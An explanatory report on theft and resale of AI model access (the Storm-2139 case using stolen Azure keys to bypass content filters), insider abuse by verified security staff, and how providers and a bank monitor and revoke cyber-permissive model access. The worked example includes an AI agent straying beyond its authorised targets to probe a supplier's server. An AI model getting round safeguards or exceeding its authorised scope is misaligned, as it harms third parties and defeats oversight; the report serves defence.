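Many of them wanted pictures that Microsoft forbids, especially sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. Microsoft puts the number of harmful images in the thousands. Of the seven unnamed users in the complaint, four made such images, while the other three got in but apparently made nothing prohibited. They may just have wanted a free service. The security company Sysdig found other motives in the wider trade. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes sales to people whom AI providers had banned and to buyers in countries under sanctions. (LLMjacking is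 the use of someone else's access to a large language model.)

The number of buyers is uncertain. Someone claimed in an email to Microsoft's lawyers that one relay had more than 3,500 users, but several of the people who wrote to the lawyers were suspected members trying to blame each other.

### How Microsoft found the misuse and what it did

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that customers' keys were being used to generate prohibited content. Its service screens requests and results with classifiers, looks for patterns of abuse in each customer's use, and sends flagged material to human reviewers. Microsoft does not say in its complaint which of these checks detected the misuse. The misuse was fairly conspicuous because it included sexual images of film stars, which few businesses have a reason to generate.

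Microsoft cancelled the stolen keys and gave the customers new ones. It says the misuse would otherwise have continued beyond September. According to the complaint, the fraudulent traffic ran from 26 July to at least 17 September, so some of it continued for about seven weeks after the discovery. Any single key may not have worked that long, because the group had keys from several customers and Microsoft doesn't say when it replaced each one.

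Three months later, Microsoft filed a lawsuit under seal against ten unidentified people, and the court let it seize a website central to the operation. When the case became public in January 2025, members of the group began accusing one another, and some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

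Microsoft also identified suspects in Illinois and Florida but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It dropped its claims against the Illinois suspect but kept the right to sue again, and said it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement in the United States and abroad.

Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) lists the case before Judge Michael Nachmanoff in the Eastern District of Virginia. There appears to be no public report of a judgment, settlement or arrest since the February filing, so Microsoft's claims remain allegations. As an alternative to proving its actual losses, Microsoft asked for $200 to $2,500 for each of the at least 2,500 times the defendants allegedly bypassed its controls, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million. Even if Microsoft won, it would have difficulty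 collecting from defendants in four jurisdictions.

### The trade in 2026

Microsoft said the seizure strongly deterred the group's members, but others continued to steal and resell model access. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) describes several thefts that Mandiant, its incident-response business, investigated that year. Some criminals now specialise in breaking into companies, while others run "LLM Mixers", services that pool stolen access and resell it.

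*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day and that the largest bills reached $1 million. One thief who supplied a resale service called Jet Night made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. Jet Night charged subscribers about $60 a month for a service that would legitimately cost $100 to $250.

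In each of these cases, a company noticed the theft and called in Mandiant, so the cases probably overstate the typical loss. They also measure only the damage after a theft, not how many AI keys leak or how long a leaked key goes unused.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, that attackers using AI can find a forgotten key "in minutes". This is the closest thing to a figure for speed, but it describes how fast searches have become and is not an average from an experiment.

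*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said attackers combine ready-made hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". So some resold access is now used for intrusions as well as for generating images.

Resold access is not always stolen. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes sellers in Beijing who forward customers' requests to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) reports that the ten cheapest relays sold access at median discounts of 94% to 98%. Stolen keys could explain these prices, but so could creating accounts in bulk to collect free credit, which Lenhard had seen while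 working on an AI gateway. The NCSC's phrase does not show how much of the supply comes from theft.

### Why a permissive key would be worth more

Anyone can buy ordinary model access, so a thief selling it competes mainly on price. A stolen key to a cyber-permissive project gives buyers access that no public subscription includes. In OpenAI's August test, the Daybreak Red model completed nearly all the offensive requests, while the public model completed hardly any. Storm-2139's customers relied on tools designed to bypass Microsoft's filters, and the holder of a red-team key would face far fewer filters.

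The approval would also make a thief harder to detect. Requests for exploits look normal on a red team's account, unlike the celebrity pictures that looked wrong on a business account, so the provider would have to notice that the targets had changed or that the requests came from a new place.

Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google's threat intelligence group, told journalists in Warsaw that nobody on criminal forums pays much for a private AI account but that company accounts do sell, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026). Average prices for AI accounts on those forums more than doubled in 2026. No price for a key to a cyber-permissive model appears to be public.

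The premium for a permissive key may be smaller than one would expect from the refusal rates. Attackers can run open models that refuse little, and the NCSC thinks current hacking tools add no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. Reselling a permissive key widely would also be a poor choice, because thousands of subscribers would soon draw attention to it. The thief would do better to keep it or sell it to one buyer who used it sparingly, and the resulting bill would be far below $1 million.

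### Why the owner gets the bill and the blame

The provider charges a key's owner for every request made with the key. Microsoft alleges that Storm-2139 drained paying customers' balances, and it does not mention any refund in the complaint.

When someone misuses a stolen key, its owner is the first suspect. Microsoft's customer agreement makes customers responsible for any use that breaks its terms. After confirming abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, usually gives the customer a chance to explain or fix the problem, and may suspend the service. A customer could therefore first learn of a theft from an email about pornographic images that none of its staff made.

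Stolen keys are a more serious problem when they are used for hacking. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found criminal forums selling an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen keys. The provider's records would link an attack to the key's owner, and a Daybreak customer might also owe the uncapped indemnity.

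There is a reasonable case for this rule, because the customer is usually the only one who can keep the key safe. But providers influence how safe it is. Microsoft advises customers to use its identity system instead of API keys for live services, or else to monitor who has the keys and change them regularly. Yet Microsoft also says keys are the default method for most Azure services, so a customer who accepts the default starts with the weaker protection.

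### Whether anyone has stolen a trusted-access key

There is strong evidence that thieves steal and trade companies' AI keys, but it does not cover keys for Daybreak or Anthropic's verification programme. Storm-2139 was active in 2024, before either existed, and Microsoft's case concerns image generation.

The Azure service did resemble trusted access in two ways. Microsoft set eligibility criteria for customers, but those checks did not stop people who held an eligible customer's key. It also gave a smaller group of approved customers full control of the content filters. A key stolen from that group would be the closest parallel to a permissive key, but Microsoft does not allege that the thieves had one.

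No public report appears to describe the sale of a trusted-access key, but this is only mildly reassuring because a thief might have one without knowing it. Some thieves test keys with tiny requests, which show that a key works but not what its project is allowed to do. A reseller who never selected Daybreak's permissive tier would see an ordinary model. OpenAI and Anthropic could check whether any stolen keys had trusted access by comparing them with their lists of approved projects.

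### What would have shortened each stage

| Stage of the theft | Control | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The key sits in code or a shared file | Secret scanning | A key stolen from a supplier or an infected machine |
| A thief tests the key | Network restrictions | A thief working inside the company's network |
| A reseller connects customers | Spending cap and alerts | A careful buyer who spends little |
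| The owner learns of the theft | Disabling the key | Other keys and hidden accounts |

Secret scanning is an automated search for text that looks like a credential. Many providers give their keys a recognisable prefix or length, and a scanner can also look for long random strings. Azure keys, for example, have 52 random letters and numbers. The scan works best before code leaves an engineer's computer, but it should also cover old versions, because a key deleted from the latest version remains in the history. When the scanner finds a key that has already been public, the company should disable it as well as delete the line, since a thief may have a copy.

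In October, intruders broke into OpenCode Console, which stores its users' AI credentials. Scanning would not have helped. Users reported charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). A company can limit this risk by keeping the key to its permissive model out of outside tools.

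Network restrictions act earlier than spending alerts because they block even a thief's first small test. A company can ask for address limits like those on GPT-6 Cyber for its other projects. It also needs to control outgoing traffic. In one case Google investigated, the attacker registered a domain that resembled the name of one of the victim's internal machines and used it to pass the victim's AI access to a resale service. Anyone skimming the logs could have mistaken the domain for the company's own.

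The interval between checks matters most for limiting spending. At $2,000 a minute, even a stolen one-hour token with the average 31 minutes left could cost about $60,000. Suppose the payments company's code scanner normally costs $50 a day. A firm cap of $200 a day would stop a theft on the scale of Jet Night within seconds if the provider enforced it immediately. An alert on the monthly invoice could arrive weeks late. The cap might also interrupt a large legitimate scan, so the programme owner's deputy needs the power to raise it at night.

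In several of Mandiant's cases, the AI services were off until intruders turned them on with stolen credentials. The company should therefore get an alert whenever anyone enables Daybreak on a project, even if no spending follows. It could also plant a fake key as a decoy, which the NCSC recommends, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. By timing how long it takes for someone to use the key, the company could measure for itself how fast thieves work.

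Disabling a stolen key cuts off access quickly. Jet Night announced several outages to its subscribers, probably because victims had found the break-ins and revoked their keys. But an intruder may have left another way in, which in one case was an account disguised as a tool for reducing bills. The company should disable the key first, then look for new accounts and find out how the key leaked before issuing a replacement, or the thief may steal the new one too.

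## Verified people and firms who turned out to be attackers

Replacing keys often and watching for theft does not stop an attacker who has legitimate access. Two cases show how attackers can gain such access. In one, three Americans carried out ransomware attacks in 2023 while working for security firms that sold help against ransomware. In the other, criminals reportedly invented companies to buy attack-simulation software from a vendor that checked its customers. The crimes in both cases took place before OpenAI opened the first trusted-access AI programme in February 2026.

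### Three incident responders who used ransomware

BlackCat, also known as ALPHV, was a ransomware business. Its developers maintained the malicious software and supplied it to partners called affiliates, who broke into organisations, encrypted their files and demanded money. The developers typically took 20% of each ransom.

On 2 October 2025 a grand jury charged Ryan Goldberg and Kevin Martin with using BlackCat against five American companies, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Indictment* (2025). Goldberg managed incident response at Sygnia, an Israeli security consultancy. Martin worked for DigitalMint, a Chicago firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs for their victims. Prosecutors later named the third conspirator as Angelo Martino, another DigitalMint negotiator.

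The five targets were a medical device company, a pharmaceutical company, a doctor's office, an engineering company and a drone manufacturer. Only the medical device company paid a ransom, which was about $1.27 million. The three men also caused a leak of patient data from the doctor's office, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. CyberScoop's *Prosecutors allege incident response pros used ALPHV/BlackCat* reports that Goldberg allegedly told the FBI he did it to get out of debt.

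Martino also committed a crime that depended on his job. The same court's *Factual Proffer* (2026), a statement of facts agreed by him and the prosecutors, describes five DigitalMint clients for whom he negotiated in 2023. He secretly told the attackers how much the clients' insurance would cover and how much the clients were prepared to offer, in return for a share of the ransoms. The clients paid about $75.3 million in total. For one hospitality company, he offered $1 million in the official chat while privately advising the attackers to keep refusing. The company had pleaded that $17 million would put it out of business, and it eventually paid about $16.5 million. The agreed facts attribute the attacks on these clients to a BlackCat affiliate and describe Martino's part as helping with the extortion, although some early press reports said he had attacked his own clients.

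| | Employer | Dismissed | Guilty plea | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Goldberg | Sygnia | No public date | December 2025 | Four years, April 2026 |
| Kevin Martin | DigitalMint | 17 June 2025 | December 2025 | Four years, April 2026 |
| Angelo Martino | DigitalMint | 4 April 2025 | April 2026 | 70 months, July 2026 |

The court scheduled a hearing for 17 September 2026 to decide how much Martino must repay his victims, according to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*. There appears to be no public report of the result.

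### What the employers knew, and when

Prosecutors have not accused either employer of taking part, and according to the agreed facts, DigitalMint did not know about Martino's leaks. The company says it learned of the investigation when the Justice Department contacted it on 3 April 2025, two years after the leaks began. It suspended his access that day and dismissed him the next. It dismissed Martin on 17 June, the day the department told it that he too was under investigation. Sygnia said only that it dismissed Goldberg as soon as it learned of the situation.

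Thaler (2026), in *DigitalMint negotiator charged with running BlackCat attacks and corrupting negotiations*, cites sources who said that a law enforcement operation against BlackCat in December 2023 first exposed the alleged collusion. If so, DigitalMint heard about it about sixteen months later.

DigitalMint says that the client, the client's lawyers and the insurer had to approve everything a negotiator sent to the attackers, and that managers could inspect the chat logins. Only three founders could start a payment. But Martino passed his information through a separate chat in BlackCat's own system and through a messaging program called Tox, probably on personal devices. DigitalMint says its controls detected nothing unusual in his negotiations.

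The firm now runs every negotiation on a platform that logs all activity, and a founder oversees each one. The platform would not record a message sent from a private phone, but a founder who followed several cases might notice that the attackers kept correctly guessing what the insurer would pay.

The hiring process had not prevented the attacks either. DigitalMint told CyberScoop that it carried out background checks, according to *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months*. Martino had worked in cybersecurity since at least 2015, including at the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. Information Age's *Cybersecurity professionals jailed for ransom attacks* reports that Martin had spent six years in the US Marine Corps and that Goldberg had also served in the military.

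CyberScoop, citing court records, also reports that Martino was already committing crimes when DigitalMint hired him in 2022. The agreed facts support this only loosely, because they date the three men's first use of ransomware to "in or around 2022" but describe only attacks from 2023. The evidence about Martin is clearer, because the Justice Department says DigitalMint hired him after the conspiracy had begun.

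No report mentions an earlier criminal record for any of the three. If they had none, a background check in 2022 would have found nothing. Annual checks would not have helped DigitalMint either, because the first arrest came in September 2025, months after the company had dismissed the two who worked there.

After the first guilty pleas, the FBI urged businesses to vet outside help with ransomware before hiring it, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Plead Guilty to Targeting Multiple U.S. Victims*. The advice is reasonable, but a client who vetted DigitalMint in 2023 would have found an established firm with sensible rules.

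Clients and partners also depend on the employer to tell them when something goes wrong. DigitalMint informed organisations it works with around the start of July 2025, about three months after it learned of the Martino investigation, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Whether Negotiator Took Slice of Hacker Payments* (2025). It may have had to stay quiet to protect the investigation. A Daybreak customer in the same position might have to tell OpenAI immediately, but only if it had reason to suspect misuse of the approved credentials. A criminal investigation into an employee's private conduct might not meet that condition. The legal or personnel department should therefore tell the programme owner at once when the company suspends anyone with access, even if nothing connects the suspension to the model.

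### Licences for invented companies

Red teams use Brute Ratel, an attack-simulation program, to imitate an intruder who is already inside a network and see whether the defenders notice. Its developer, Chetan Nayak, had worked on red teams at the security companies CrowdStrike and Mandiant. In 2022 a licence cost $2,500 per user per year, and buyers had to supply a business email address for verification, according to Tech Newsday's *Ransomware, Hacking Groups Transition To Brute Ratel From Cobalt Strike*.

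That year researchers found attackers using the software. SC Magazine's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers* gives two accounts of how they got it. Nayak blamed an aggrieved employee for leaking a customer's licence. Vitali Kremez, who ran the threat intelligence firm AdvIntel, said former members of the Conti ransomware group were creating fake American companies to pass the vendor's check. Both accounts may be true, since they appear to concern different attacks.

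The evidence for the fake companies is thin because it comes from Kremez alone, and the published reports do not name the companies or give their number. BushidoToken's *The Continuity of Conti* (2022) collects findings from Microsoft and Trend Micro that a former Conti affiliate and the operators of another ransomware group, Black Basta, used Brute Ratel. These findings make it more likely that people from Conti had the software, but do not show how they got it.

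An email address at a company domain is cheap to get, so the 2022 check was probably easy to pass. The fuller checks that OpenAI and Anthropic make would be harder for an invented company to pass, but they help less against a real company with a dishonest purpose.

Two recent American prosecutions concern companies of that kind. Both allege fraud against customers, and neither has led to a reported conviction. RansomwareHelp, a six-year-old Florida business, claimed to have 80 experts who could recover locked files without paying the attackers. FBI agents posed as both a victim and a ransomware gang. Krebs on Security's *CTO of ‘RansomwareHelp’ Indicted for Wire Fraud* (2026) reports that, according to the indictment, the firm's co-founder agreed to buy a decryption key for about $6,000 and charged the victim $16,010. A month earlier, prosecutors charged the owner of another Florida recovery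 firm over similar promises, according to the Justice Department's *Known Cybersecurity Expert and Owner of Florida Ransomware Remediation Company Charged* (2026).

RansomwareHelp had traded for six years, well beyond the one year of registration that Anthropic asks of a smaller testing firm. It would also have needed certified testers and client paperwork, and it is impossible to say whether it could have produced them. Its customers' experience suggests that a long trading history, a professional website and real clients are weak evidence of honesty.

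### The action against pirated Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a better-known program of the same type, sold by the software company Fortra. Most of the public evidence about its misuse concerns cracked copies of older versions, which anyone could run without a licence. Stricter checks on buyers would not have stopped these copies from spreading once they existed.

In April 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, which shares security information among healthcare organisations, announced legal and technical action against cracked copies of Cobalt Strike that criminals had used to spread ransomware (Microsoft, *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools*, 2023). Police had been working on the same problem since 2021, and in mid-2024 the UK's National Crime Agency led Operation Morpheus with police from six other countries. The participants reported 690 internet addresses to service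 providers in 27 countries, and 593 of them (86%) were offline by the end of the week, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike*.

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike it saw in use had fallen by 80% over two years. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that Fortra and its partners had also seized more than 200 malicious domains. A Fortra executive told Cybersecurity Dive that the domains were generally under US jurisdiction because the partners had worked through American courts.

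This is a substantial result, but the 80% is Fortra's own figure. It includes only copies that researchers could see, so it would miss criminals who hid their servers better or switched to another program, such as Brute Ratel, which was already available in 2022. The figure therefore does not measure how many attacks the action prevented. Fortra still develops and sells Cobalt Strike (*Cobalt Strike Infrastructure Changes*, November 2026), but it does not appear to have published a newer count of misuse.

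### What a provider can switch off

Fortra could not disable cracked copies itself. Its partners had to find the server that controlled each copy and get someone else to disconnect it. Nayak could do slightly more about the leaked Brute Ratel licence, because the code that attackers placed on victims' machines showed him which customer held the licence. He revoked it, but only after attackers had used it, and it is unclear whether this stopped the copies they already had.

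A hosted AI model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can refuse a customer's next request without involving a court or a foreign police force. The provider can also record each request and the account that made it, whereas the seller of an installed program may learn nothing about how customers use the program. Open-weight models lack both advantages.

How quickly a provider cuts off a verified user who turns out to be an attacker depends on when it finds out. An outside reporter seems to have been the first to alert Anthropic to the strangers using Mythos Preview in April, and DigitalMint found out through a call from the Justice Department. Logs may not help a provider find out sooner. Martino's employer could read everything he wrote in the official chat, but it looked like normal negotiating work.

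Suppose a verified engineer at the payments company asks Daybreak Red for an exploit for a flaw in a common mail server and runs it on the isolated test network, as her work requires. She keeps a copy and later uses it against a stranger's server. The provider's log contains one ordinary request. If the company then withdraws her access, she cannot ask for another exploit, but her copy still works against any mail server without the patch. If the company has zero data retention, the provider may not even have the request, and investigators will need the company's own logs.

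An exploit for one flaw is less useful to a criminal than a full copy of Cobalt Strike, because the exploit loses value as owners patch their systems. A general tool for controlling other people's machines would keep its value much longer, and red-team access may allow users to build one. So the payments company has more reason to control where such a tool is stored and who can copy it than to worry about each short script.

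### What the checks can and cannot show

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity document | Who the applicant is | Whether the applicant is honest |
| Background check | Offences that are already on record | Crimes that nobody has discovered |
| Confirmation from an employer | That the person works there | What the person does outside the firm's systems |
| Business verification | That the company exists and someone answers for it | Who really controls it, and for what purpose |
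| Professional certificate | That the holder has the skill | How the holder will use it |

Goldberg, Martin and Martino would probably have passed the identity and employment checks, since they were real people with real security jobs. A certificate could even indicate greater risk, because the skill that qualifies a tester for red-team access also makes a dishonest tester more dangerous. Dropping the certificate requirement would still be unwise, since an unskilled user might damage systems by accident.

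The checks still have some value. They exclude people with known records and force a criminal to spend time and money on a plausible company. They also connect a real name to whatever the account does, which should make it riskier to use the model for a crime. Martino's behavior is consistent with this, since he leaked through a separate channel that his employer could not read. A verified criminal might likewise use an open-weight model for the incriminating part of an attack and the approved one only for requests that look like work.

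There is no good estimate of how common such people are. CyberScoop calls Martino's case extreme and rare, but three convictions and one researcher's account of fake companies are not enough to establish a rate. The men were also discovered through an operation against the gang they worked with. A company that approves 75 testers should not assume that any of them is a criminal, nor rely on a clean record to rule it out.

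The payments company could require a second engineer to check any exploit against the test's written authorisation and approve it before it leaves the test network. Two colleagues can still conspire, as Martin and Martino did at DigitalMint, so the approver should come from another team when the work involves a tool that could be reused against strangers.

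## From a warning sign to revocation: a worked example

After a company passes the provider's checks, it can detect misuse only from what its users do. It usually has to decide how much access to withdraw before it knows whether anyone has done anything wrong. The provider and the company each hold part of the evidence.

### What each side can see

The provider's classifiers screen prompts and outputs, and the provider stores them so that software can compare requests made on different days. By default, OpenAI keeps API content for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from its Mythos-class models for 30 days, or longer if its systems have flagged them or the law requires it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026, allows only a small group of approved reviewers to read this material, for example after an automated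 flag. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

Neither provider knows that a penetration test ended last Friday, that a target belongs to a supplier, or that a tester has just resigned. The customer knows all this and can often see the requests too. OpenAI's *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account* warns staff that their administrators may be able to read and export prompts, files and outputs, and to see sign-in and device information. Anthropic's customers may have to set up some of this visibility themselves. In July, *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) reported that activity in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, did not appear in its formal audit logs, and that administrators could get it only through a separate data stream they had to configure.

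Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, also cites a 2026 Ponemon Institute report in which organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident. By then, the provider may have deleted the earliest prompts more than a month earlier. A customer that wants to investigate such an incident therefore needs to keep its own copy of the records for much longer than 30 days.

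### Why the Cyber Verification Program requires retention

Anthropic requires data retention from everyone in its programme unless it has granted an exemption. A single request often reveals very little. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through, and each version alone may look like a typing error. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September, adds that some of the misuse it had seen involved stolen customer credentials. Stolen credentials are hard to detect without comparing an account's traffic with its normal behaviour.

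Organisations already exempt from retention on Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use the whole programme without retention, but only for internal work. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers. Only exempt organisations can currently use the programme on Amazon Bedrock, because Bedrock does not yet support the human review of flags that the programme requires by default.

Anthropic plans a third arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the customer can store the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software would still search the records for patterns, but it would send its flags to the customer, whose staff would review them. On 2 December Anthropic still described the arrangement as not generally available.

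OpenAI has a similar system, Private Safety Processing, for projects with zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems look for patterns across related requests, which stay on the customer's infrastructure. The customer receives the full alert, but OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity. OpenAI can therefore suspend a customer without knowing what the tester typed, and the customer decides whether to reveal it in an appeal.

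Projects with zero retention also face extra blocks on individual requests, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. OpenAI may end zero retention for certain models by notifying the customer in writing, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that the classifiers flag.

### Four kinds of warning sign

A warning sign can concern the person, the credential, the use or the agreement. Sorting signs this way helps because different departments notice different kinds, and each kind has its own innocent explanations.

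| Concerns | Examples | Who usually notices first | Common innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | Resignation, suspension, move to another team | Human resources or a line manager | People change jobs |
| The credential | Use from two places at once, refused sign-ins, a key nobody listed | The customer's identity team, sometimes the provider | Travel, faulty software |
| The use | A spike in requests, an unlisted target, repeated safety errors | The customer for targets, the provider for content | A deadline, a wrong setting |
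| The agreement | An acquisition, a new client service, a lapsed certificate | Legal, sales or compliance | Ordinary business |

Some warning signs look the same whether the cause is an attack or a mistake. When Anthropic refuses to exchange a program's signed token for an access token, it always returns the same error so that an attacker cannot learn which check failed. Anthropic's *WIF reference* explains that the reason appears only in the customer's authentication history. One listed reason is a reused signed token, which could mean that the token was stolen or that the program's retry code is faulty. To find out, the identity team has to check which machine sent the second request.

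### Why one alert should not end access

Suppose a bank has 100 approved users who each work 220 days a year, which makes 22,000 user-days. A user misuses the model on one of them. The bank's monitoring catches 90% of misuse and raises an alert on 1% of innocent user-days.

With a 1% false-alarm rate over 21,999 innocent user-days, the bank should expect about 220 false alarms in the year, roughly one every working day. It also has a 90% chance of a true alert. The probability that any given alert is real is therefore 0.9 ÷ 220.9, or about 0.4% (one in 245).

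Better detection would hardly help, because even if the monitoring caught every case, only one alert in 221 would be real. Reducing the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would help far more, because about one alert in 25 would then be real.

Ending everyone's access after a single alert would be much worse than suspending one person. With 100 users, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, so the bank would shut down the whole programme on about 140 of its 220 working days.

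The cost of interrupting access affects how strong the evidence for doing so needs to be. Suppose each user's lost day of access costs $1,000. Suspending one person for a day after every alert would cost about $220,000 a year in false alarms and catch the real case nine times in ten, so it is worthwhile only if the misuse would have cost more than about $244,000. Shutting out all 100 users would cost $14 million a year and be worthwhile only if the misuse would have cost more than $15 million.

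A second alert about the same person on the same day makes real misuse much more likely. If two checks have the same error rates and fail independently, both will be wrong on 0.01% of innocent user-days, or about 2.2 times a year, and both will catch a real case 81% of the time. About one double alert in four would be real, and suspending the person would be worth the cost if the misuse would have cost more than about $2,700.

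But real checks are seldom independent. A deadline can cause both a spike in requests and a late-night sign-in, so two alerts about usage should count for less than one about usage and one about the credential. The single day of misuse is also an assumption, since nobody has a good estimate of how often misuse happens. If a thief used a stolen key for three weeks, there would be many more chances to catch them.

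### From a question to ending all access

These figures justify starting with the least disruptive response and moving to a wider one only when the evidence supports it. The bank's procedure has four steps.

| Step | What justifies it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Question the user | One ordinary alert | Security operations manager |
| Suspend the user or agent | Signs of two different kinds, a target outside the authorisation, or no answer by the end of the day | Incident lead on duty |
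| Disable the project | A leaked or unlisted key, or misuse that the bank cannot trace to one user | Incident lead, through the API owner on call |
| End all access | A compromised administrator or sign-in system, or no way to tell which projects are safe | Incident lead, who phones the programme owner at once |

The bank can skip steps when an alert is reliable. A check that compares a target with the authorised list produces very few false alarms, because the address is either on the list or not. One such alert therefore justifies an immediate suspension. A spike in requests is weaker evidence and warrants only a phone call.

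### A bank's red team through one week

The bank has 30 red-team testers and 70 defenders. It uses OpenAI's Daybreak Red and Blue, with zero data retention and Private Safety Processing on its API projects. It also has Anthropic's Red Team Access. This week the red team is due to test the bank's mobile app. The written authorisation starts on Wednesday and lists the servers the team may attack.

On Monday one tester makes 3,000 requests, although she normally makes about 400 a day. OpenAI has little reason to notice, because exploit requests are normal on a red-team account. The bank's security operations manager can see that no test is under way, so he calls the tester. He phones because someone using a stolen login might answer a chat message. She says she is preparing exploits on the isolated test network, which the bank's rules allow, and he confirms from the network's log that her traffic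 stayed there.

The manager does not suspend her account. He saves the request counts, her explanation and the part of the log that supports it. The bank does not have to tell OpenAI, since nothing now suggests unauthorised use. If she had been unreachable all day, the incident lead would have suspended her account that evening, because an unexplained spike may mean that a thief is using it.

On Wednesday afternoon the bank's outbound network log shows the red team's AI agent connecting to an address not on the list. The agent has followed a link in the app to a credit-scoring supplier and sent two probes to the supplier's server. The incident lead isolates the agent's machine from the network, which takes seconds, then has the API owner on call stop the agent's service account from getting new tokens. The rest of the project keeps running, because the logs show that only this agent left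 the authorised systems.

Before anyone restarts the machine, the lead copies its disk, the agent's prompts and actions, the network log and the version of the authorised list in force that afternoon. He also records who gave the agent its task. He writes to OpenAI within the hour, as its participant terms require, and the bank's legal team phones the supplier. The bank could have stopped the agent earlier if it had followed OpenAI's advice to check each action against the approved scope and to block actions whenever that check is unavailable.

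On Thursday a malware analyst's script receives 40 errors marked "cyber_policy", the code OpenAI uses for its cyber safeguards. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean OpenAI has found a violation. The bank's programme coordinator first checks the model, the project and the request settings. A software update has removed the setting that selects Daybreak, so OpenAI has been treating the analyst's requests like those of an ordinary customer.

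The analyst keeps his access, but the coordinator pauses the script until someone fixes it, because enough suspicious requests can lead OpenAI to suspend access for a time. With each request, the bank's programs send OpenAI a safety identifier, a code that distinguishes one user from another. Because it has these codes, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings, instead of the whole organisation. The coordinator saves the error messages, request numbers and times. She has no duty to report the errors, but if they continue after the repair, she will contact OpenAI's support team, leaving out passwords, exploit targets and confidential data.

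The errors would have been more alarming in a project without zero retention, where OpenAI returns the same code after it suspends access. The coordinator would have had to check whether anyone at the bank could still use the models.

On Friday morning the head of the red team resigns, with four weeks' notice, to join a consultancy. Human resources tells the programme owner the same morning. Nobody suspects him of anything, but he will spend his remaining weeks handing over work and no longer needs the permissive models. The programme owner decides to withdraw his access to them that day and leave him an ordinary account.

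The identity team first exports his work conversations, because OpenAI handles a removed member's data under the workspace's retention policy and his records might otherwise be lost. The team then removes him from the Daybreak group in the bank's own sign-in system. Removing him only in ChatGPT might not last, because OpenAI warns that automatic provisioning can add a person back at a later synchronisation.

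The coordinator then searches for his keys. His personal Anthropic key would otherwise work for another four weeks, so she deletes it. She also finds an OpenAI key that is missing from the bank's list. He created it in September for a project with GPT-5.6 Cyber. OpenAI's usage figures show 60 requests with this key on Thursday night, but the bank's network log shows none of them leaving the building.

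Somebody has therefore used the key from outside. The bank now has one warning sign about the person and another about the credential, but does not yet know who made the requests. The incident lead suspends the red team's head, and the API owner deletes the key and turns off Daybreak for the project. The testers who use that project lose access to its permissive models over the weekend, although they can still work through ChatGPT. The lead keeps the key's identifier, its usage record and the stored prompts, and immediately reports the suspicion to OpenAI.

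The head of the red team says he used the key at home to finish a report. The prompts are consistent with this, but the bank cannot inspect his home computer without his consent, and a copied exploit would still work after the bank deleted the key. The bank must therefore complete a personnel investigation as well as a technical one. Because its application for Red Team Access named him, it must also give Anthropic the name of the new team leader.

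The bank does not end all access, because the key worked in only one project. If the head of the red team had also been an owner of the API organisation, he could have created keys or enabled Daybreak in other projects, and the incident lead would have had to turn Daybreak off in every project until someone had checked them all.

### How long a cut-off takes

| Action | When it takes effect | What may keep working |
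|---|---|---|
| Remove a member from a ChatGPT workspace | Immediately | The person's API keys |
| Turn off Daybreak for a workspace role | About 10 minutes | API projects with Daybreak |
| Turn off Daybreak for an API project | Up to about 15 minutes | The project's keys, with ordinary safeguards |
| Stop a program obtaining new OpenAI tokens | At its next attempt to get one | Probably its current token, for up to an hour |
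| Archive an Anthropic federation rule | Immediately for new tokens | Existing tokens, until they expire |

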